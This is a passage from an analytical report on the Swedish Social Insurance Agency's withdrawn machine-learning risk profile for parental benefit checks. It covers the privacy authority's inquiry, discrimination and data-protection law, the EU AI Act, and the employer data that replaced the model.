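The agency's argument that disclosure would help people cheat is convincing for some of the information the reporters wanted. A parent who knew the model's input variables and weights could adjust a claim to keep the score low. If length mattered, for instance, the parent could split a long absence into several claims. An agency can reasonably keep such details from the public, but the risk of cheating is no reason to keep them from an independent auditor.

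It is much harder to see how results broken down by sex or foreign background would help anyone cheat, because a claimant cannot change either one to get a lower score. ISF had published such results in 2018. When Lighthouse Reports asked how newer ones could help people evade checks, Försäkringskassan declined to explain.

At best, the agency could have argued that such figures would show men, for example, that they were less likely to be caught. But it had already published a fact more useful to a would-be cheat. In 2017 it contacted employers and preschools to check only about 1 percent of all claimants. Learning that the risk is somewhat lower for men adds little to that.

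The agency gave the same reason for not explaining why it defines fraud using a two-day cutoff: an explanation would "make it easier for those who want to commit fraud". But the cutoff is already public in the 2023 memo. It is used to classify errors that staff have already found, as part of a statistical estimate, and the memo does not use it to choose whom to check. Knowing why the agency chose two days would not help a parent get a false claim past a caseworker.

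Secrecy also weakens the safeguards Tenje relied on. She cited a legal basis for the agency's use of personal data, pointed out that people who feel discriminated against can complain to the Equality Ombudsman, and said she assumed that the agency applied the law correctly. She did not mention the differences between groups that had prompted the debate. A parent would need figures that the agency was withholding to complain about those differences. Riksrevisionen also found in 2026 that the state does not work effectively against ethnic discrimination in agency decisions, which gives reason to doubt that correct application of the law can be taken for granted.

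## The privacy authority's inquiry, the withdrawal and the law

### IMY's inquiry

Four months after Tenje's answer, the privacy authority, IMY, opened an inquiry into whether the selection of parents for targeted checks complied with the GDPR and the Swedish rules that supplement it. Its letter to the agency dated 19 June, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), cited the Lighthouse Reports article of November 2024 as one reason for the inquiry.

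IMY asked the agency to describe any AI system or algorithm it used and say when it had started using it. It also asked which personal data the agency processed, how many people the data concerned, how long the agency kept it, and whether it included data about people other than the claimants. IMY also requested a copy of any data protection impact assessment the agency had done.

These were opening questions, and IMY planned to ask more precise ones about legality later. It did not ask at this stage how the model treated different groups or whether it made automated decisions. IMY said it could issue a reprimand, order changes or, in some cases, impose a fine. It also asked Försäkringskassan to describe current conditions, which changed before Försäkringskassan answered.

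The agency's reply was due on 22 August and arrived on 5 September. According to IMY, the agency wrote that it had used a machine-learning risk profile but had stopped just over a month earlier, so around the end of July or the start of August. It also wrote that it had no current plans to use the profile again for this benefit.

IMY closed the case on 18 November because the processing it had meant to examine had stopped. It did not assess whether the processing was legal, so it neither cleared the model nor found a breach. Its decision does not mention what data the model used or whether Försäkringskassan had done an impact assessment.

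IMY could have continued its inquiry, because the GDPR allows an authority to reprimand an organisation for past processing that broke the rules. Försäkringskassan had used the model for more than a decade. Computer Weekly quotes Måns Lysén, an IMY lawyer who worked on the case, as saying that "any risks with the system have ceased". That is true for new claims, but a ruling could still have mattered to parents the model had already selected, and could have guided the agency's use of other risk profiles.

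### Why the agency stopped

Computer Weekly reported that the agency had suspended the model after IMY intervened. A spokesperson gave the magazine a different reason, saying the agency had stopped using the profile in order to assess whether it complied with the EU's AI Act. The agency did not plan to bring it back, because it now received other data, including absence data from employers, that it expected to be fairly accurate.

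The dates are consistent with IMY's letter having prompted the withdrawal. Försäkringskassan had kept the model for about eight months after the investigation came out. On 26 May 2025, less than four weeks before the letter, it was still telling the government that risk profiles were an effective tool, and it gave temporary parental benefit as an example of where it used them before payment. By about six weeks after the letter, it had stopped using the model. But the timing cannot prove that the letter caused the withdrawal, and only the agency's internal records could show when it first considered withdrawing the model.

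The AI Act is a weaker explanation for the timing. In February 2025 Socialdepartementet expected the act to apply from August 2026, a year after the withdrawal. The act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring high-risk systems already in use into compliance. Its bans on certain uses of AI had applied since February 2025, so the agency could already check the model against those. But an agency can assess a system while it is running, and the spokesperson did not explain why this one had to be switched off first.

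The agency could do without the model because of the employer data. The press account may also be right, since a regulator's letter may have led the agency to review a model it no longer much needed.

### Was it unlawful discrimination?

Sweden's Discrimination Act bans discrimination in social insurance on seven grounds: sex, transgender identity or expression, ethnicity, religion or other belief, disability, sexual orientation and age. The act is relevant to the findings on women and, because ethnicity includes national origin, to those on people with a foreign background.

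Income and education are not protected grounds under the Discrimination Act. A parent on a low income would have to show a link to a protected ground or rely on public authorities' more general duty to be objective and treat people equally. Riksrevisionen notes that unjustified differences in treatment can breach that duty even where the Act does not apply.

The legal argument would also depend on the model's input variables. If the model gave women higher scores because they were women, the claim would be direct discrimination. If it used only variables that look neutral, such as past benefit use, the claim would be indirect discrimination. This occurs when an apparently neutral rule or procedure particularly disadvantages people of, for example, a certain sex or ethnicity, even if nobody intended it. The procedure is still lawful if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate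 and necessary to achieve it.

The agency would first dispute that being selected is a disadvantage, but this argument is weak where selection leads to a control investigation. The agency's aim of stopping wrong payments is clearly legitimate. The model found more errors than random checks did, which suggests it was an appropriate means to that end.

Necessity is the hardest part for the agency to prove, because it has not shown that a less unequal method would have worked less well. The agency expects employer data to be fairly accurate, which suggests that an alternative existed by 2025 but is little evidence of whether one existed in 2017. The agency would probably find the gap for women harder to justify than the gap for people with a foreign background, since a higher mistake rate may explain part of the gap for people with a foreign background.

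There are few precedents, and few have come from complaints to the Equality Ombudsman (DO), which enforces the act. DO can examine Försäkringskassan's decisions, a power it lacks for most state agencies. Riksrevisionen reviewed how DO had used its powers over 92 state authorities. Between 2022 and 2024, DO received 41 complaints of ethnic discrimination in social insurance, unemployment insurance and student finance, and investigated none of them. Across all the areas Riksrevisionen examined, DO handled 20 investigations concerning ethnicity from January 2022 to June 2025. None had led to criticism or legal action by then, though four were still open.

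Under DO's guidelines, the lack of an identifiable victim counts against opening a case, which is a serious obstacle when the evidence is a statistical pattern. Riksrevisionen recommended that DO consider using its powers even without an individual victim, for example by opening investigations on its own initiative.

### What the GDPR requires

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. This includes systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that is used to make decisions significantly affecting them. The organisation must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and how it will address them. A model that scores parents who claim a benefit with hundreds of thousands of recipients would very likely need an impact assessment. If Försäkringskassan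 carried one out, it would show whether the agency had considered the risk of unequal selection.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. National law can permit such decisions if it provides suitable safeguards.

The agency has a good argument that Article 22 does not apply to an ordinary check, because a caseworker decides on independent evidence. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts, that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

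The fixed rule for control investigations comes closer to that situation, because the score helped determine which errors went to the investigators. A court would have to decide whether a caseworker finding a wrong date on a form is enough human involvement, and whether opening an investigation affects a parent significantly enough. It would also need to know how long the agency kept the rule, which is documented only for the years around 2017.

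### The AI Act

Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if public authorities use it to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The agency could argue that its model did none of this because it only chose which claims a person would check. The act exempts some systems that only prepare for a human assessment, but not if they profile people, and scoring parents by their risk of error looks like profiling.

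High-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight, among other things. Public authorities must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use one. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules beyond August 2026. The agency had already withdrawn the model by then, so the timetable matters mainly for its other risk profiles.

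A Swedish government inquiry proposed that the Post and Telecom Authority supervise AI used for public benefits and that IMY supervise AI used for law enforcement. Försäkringskassan's response, *Betänkandet Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* (2026), supports IMY's objection that the two areas overlap. The agency thinks authorities that both pay benefits and look for fraud may count as law enforcement under the EU AI Act. If so, its selection of cases would be closer to police work than its defence of the model suggested.

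The act's ban on social scoring covers systems that score people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to harmful treatment that is disproportionate or occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. A model that used only benefit records to select benefit claims would avoid the problem of unrelated contexts, but any harmful treatment it led to could still be disproportionate. The agency has not disclosed whether its model used only benefit records.

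### Chapter 114 of the Social Insurance Code

Chapter 114 of the Social Insurance Code contains Sweden's own rules on how the agency may use personal data. A new version, which took effect on 15 February 2024, allows the agency to process personal data when necessary for checks to prevent and detect wrong payments and benefit crime. Tenje cited this legal basis in her answer to parliament.

Regeringen's *En ny dataskyddsreglering på socialförsäkringsområdet* (2023), the bill behind the new chapter, describes this as an extension of the purposes for which the agency could use data. That raises the question of what legal basis the agency had relied on for the previous ten years. The older rules may already have covered its checks, since the new provision is meant for checks outside the handling of individual cases, and since 2016 the agency had checked these claims as part of handling them.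 A full inquiry by IMY could have settled the question.

The new chapter also bars the agency from running searches designed to select people on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, with an exception for health data. Sex, income and education are not sensitive data under the GDPR, so this rule would not have kept them out of the model. Parents also cannot use the GDPR's general right to object to processing that the chapter permits.

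A later government inquiry proposed going further by replacing the detailed list of purposes with a broader provision, explicitly naming data analysis and selection, and giving the agency more room to process sensitive data. It also proposed keeping methods, models and risk factors secret if disclosure could undermine the checks.

Försäkringskassan supported most of this in its response of 23 February 2026, *Ett datalyft mot fel, fusk och frånvaro (SOU 2025:108)*. It argued that the existing list of purposes is vague and overlapping, so staff waste time working out which one applies. It wanted the law to mention data analysis and selection expressly to make the legal basis clearer, but not as a separate purpose. It questioned a proposal to keep personal data used in such analysis secret for up to fifty years, since the limit for comparable work at other agencies is twenty.

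Two days later, Sweden's national human rights institution, Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter, advised against the proposal on data analysis and selection. In its *Remissvar över betänkandet Ett datalyft mot fel, fusk och frånvaro (SOU 2025:108)* (2026), the institute accepted that data and AI can help money reach the people entitled to it, but objected that the inquiry had not properly analysed the risks. The inquiry had left the agencies to work out how to train and use models without discriminating, and had not considered whether the models would count as high-risk under the AI Act or might amount to social scoring. The institute also feared that secrecy about the models would make supervision harder.

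The institute found it remarkable that the inquiry had not discussed earlier experience with AI in social insurance, and cited the withdrawn model as an example. This is a strong objection. The agency is right that a clearer legal basis would help it and make the law easier to follow, but it would not make the selection of people equal. A law that widens the agency's powers and adds secrecy should at least guarantee that someone independent can test the results. In 2024 this was possible only because ISF held a copy of the data.

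### What replaced the model

Employers file monthly tax returns that list each employee, and the agency can now use them to check whether a parent was working on the days claimed. The risk-scoring model estimated which claims were likely to contain an error, whereas the returns can show that a specific claim conflicts with an employer's record. If the agency checks all claims against the returns, it does not need to predict which parents are likely to be wrong.

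The comparison also targets the most expensive error, which is parents working while claiming temporary or ordinary parental benefit. The agency estimates that this error costs about SEK 2.2 billion a year and classes SEK 1.6 billion of that as intentional.

The new data arrive with some delay, so they are less useful for stopping a payment in advance, and they do not show whether the child was at preschool. The inquiry proposed a national register of children's absence to provide this information. The agency wanted better access to such data but thought that collecting them from municipalities might work better than a register. Employers also make mistakes in their returns, and the agency agreed that more needs to be known about how often this happens. If such mistakes are more common in sectors that employ many women or many people born abroad, these parents could again face more unfounded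 checks, though each would have a specific record to dispute.

The agency still uses other risk profiles. *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026), Försäkringskassan's March report to the government, describes them as an integrated part of the agency's work and mentions that its analysis models sometimes have machine-learning components. One profile compares sickness benefit payments with employers' returns. A pilot project combines risk-based selection with network analysis, after the agency found that a group of 8 percent accounted for 80 percent of deliberate wrong payments. According to the agency, the pilot has led to larger repayment claims and a higher share of police reports than its ordinary checks.

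The agency also has an internal review process meant to ensure that its AI models comply with the law and that staff have dealt with any risks. How well this process guards against unequal selection depends on whether the agency checks a model's results once it is running.

### Screening profiles and following up results

Riksrevisionen's 2026 audit shows that Försäkringskassan staff review profiles beforehand and remove or adjust indicators that could lead to discrimination. This can catch obvious problems, such as a variable that records where someone was born. It is much less reliable against indirect discrimination, which the agency can detect only by examining whom the profile selects.

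Riksrevisionen found that the seven agencies it audited seldom did this kind of follow-up, and it could name only a few exceptions. The Swedish Public Employment Service, for instance, uses a model to assess how much support jobseekers need. It currently reviews the model only before updates but plans to examine the results more regularly.

Försäkringskassan told the auditors that it was developing a method to follow up the risk of indirect discrimination in profiles already in use. The method is meant to show whether people with any of the protected characteristics are overrepresented among those selected, which the agency says can be hard to judge in advance. This is the right thing to test, but the agency had told Lighthouse Reports that it already used its own procedure for this. Its continued work on a follow-up method suggests that it did not routinely apply the older procedure to profiles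 in use, or did not consider it sufficient.

Several agencies told Riksrevisionen that they were unsure which personal data they could lawfully use to look for ethnic discrimination. The concern is reasonable, but Riksrevisionen points out that country of birth does not always count as sensitive data, and that most of the agencies had not investigated which methods they could use. There is also much less uncertainty about data on sex, which Försäkringskassan already uses to break down its published benefit statistics.

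The Swedish government replied on 20 August 2026. It agreed that weak preventive work creates a clear risk that discrimination goes undetected, and said that uncertainty about methods must not hinder this work. It instructed DO to help agencies investigate discrimination risks, including those from AI and automated decisions, in consultation with IMY and in cooperation with the seven audited agencies. DO must report by 1 March 2028.

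Riksrevisionen had also asked the government to follow up on whether agencies investigate these risks, but the government announced no separate measure for this in its reply. Both the audit and DO's new task concern ethnic discrimination, so neither covers the model's unequal selection of women.
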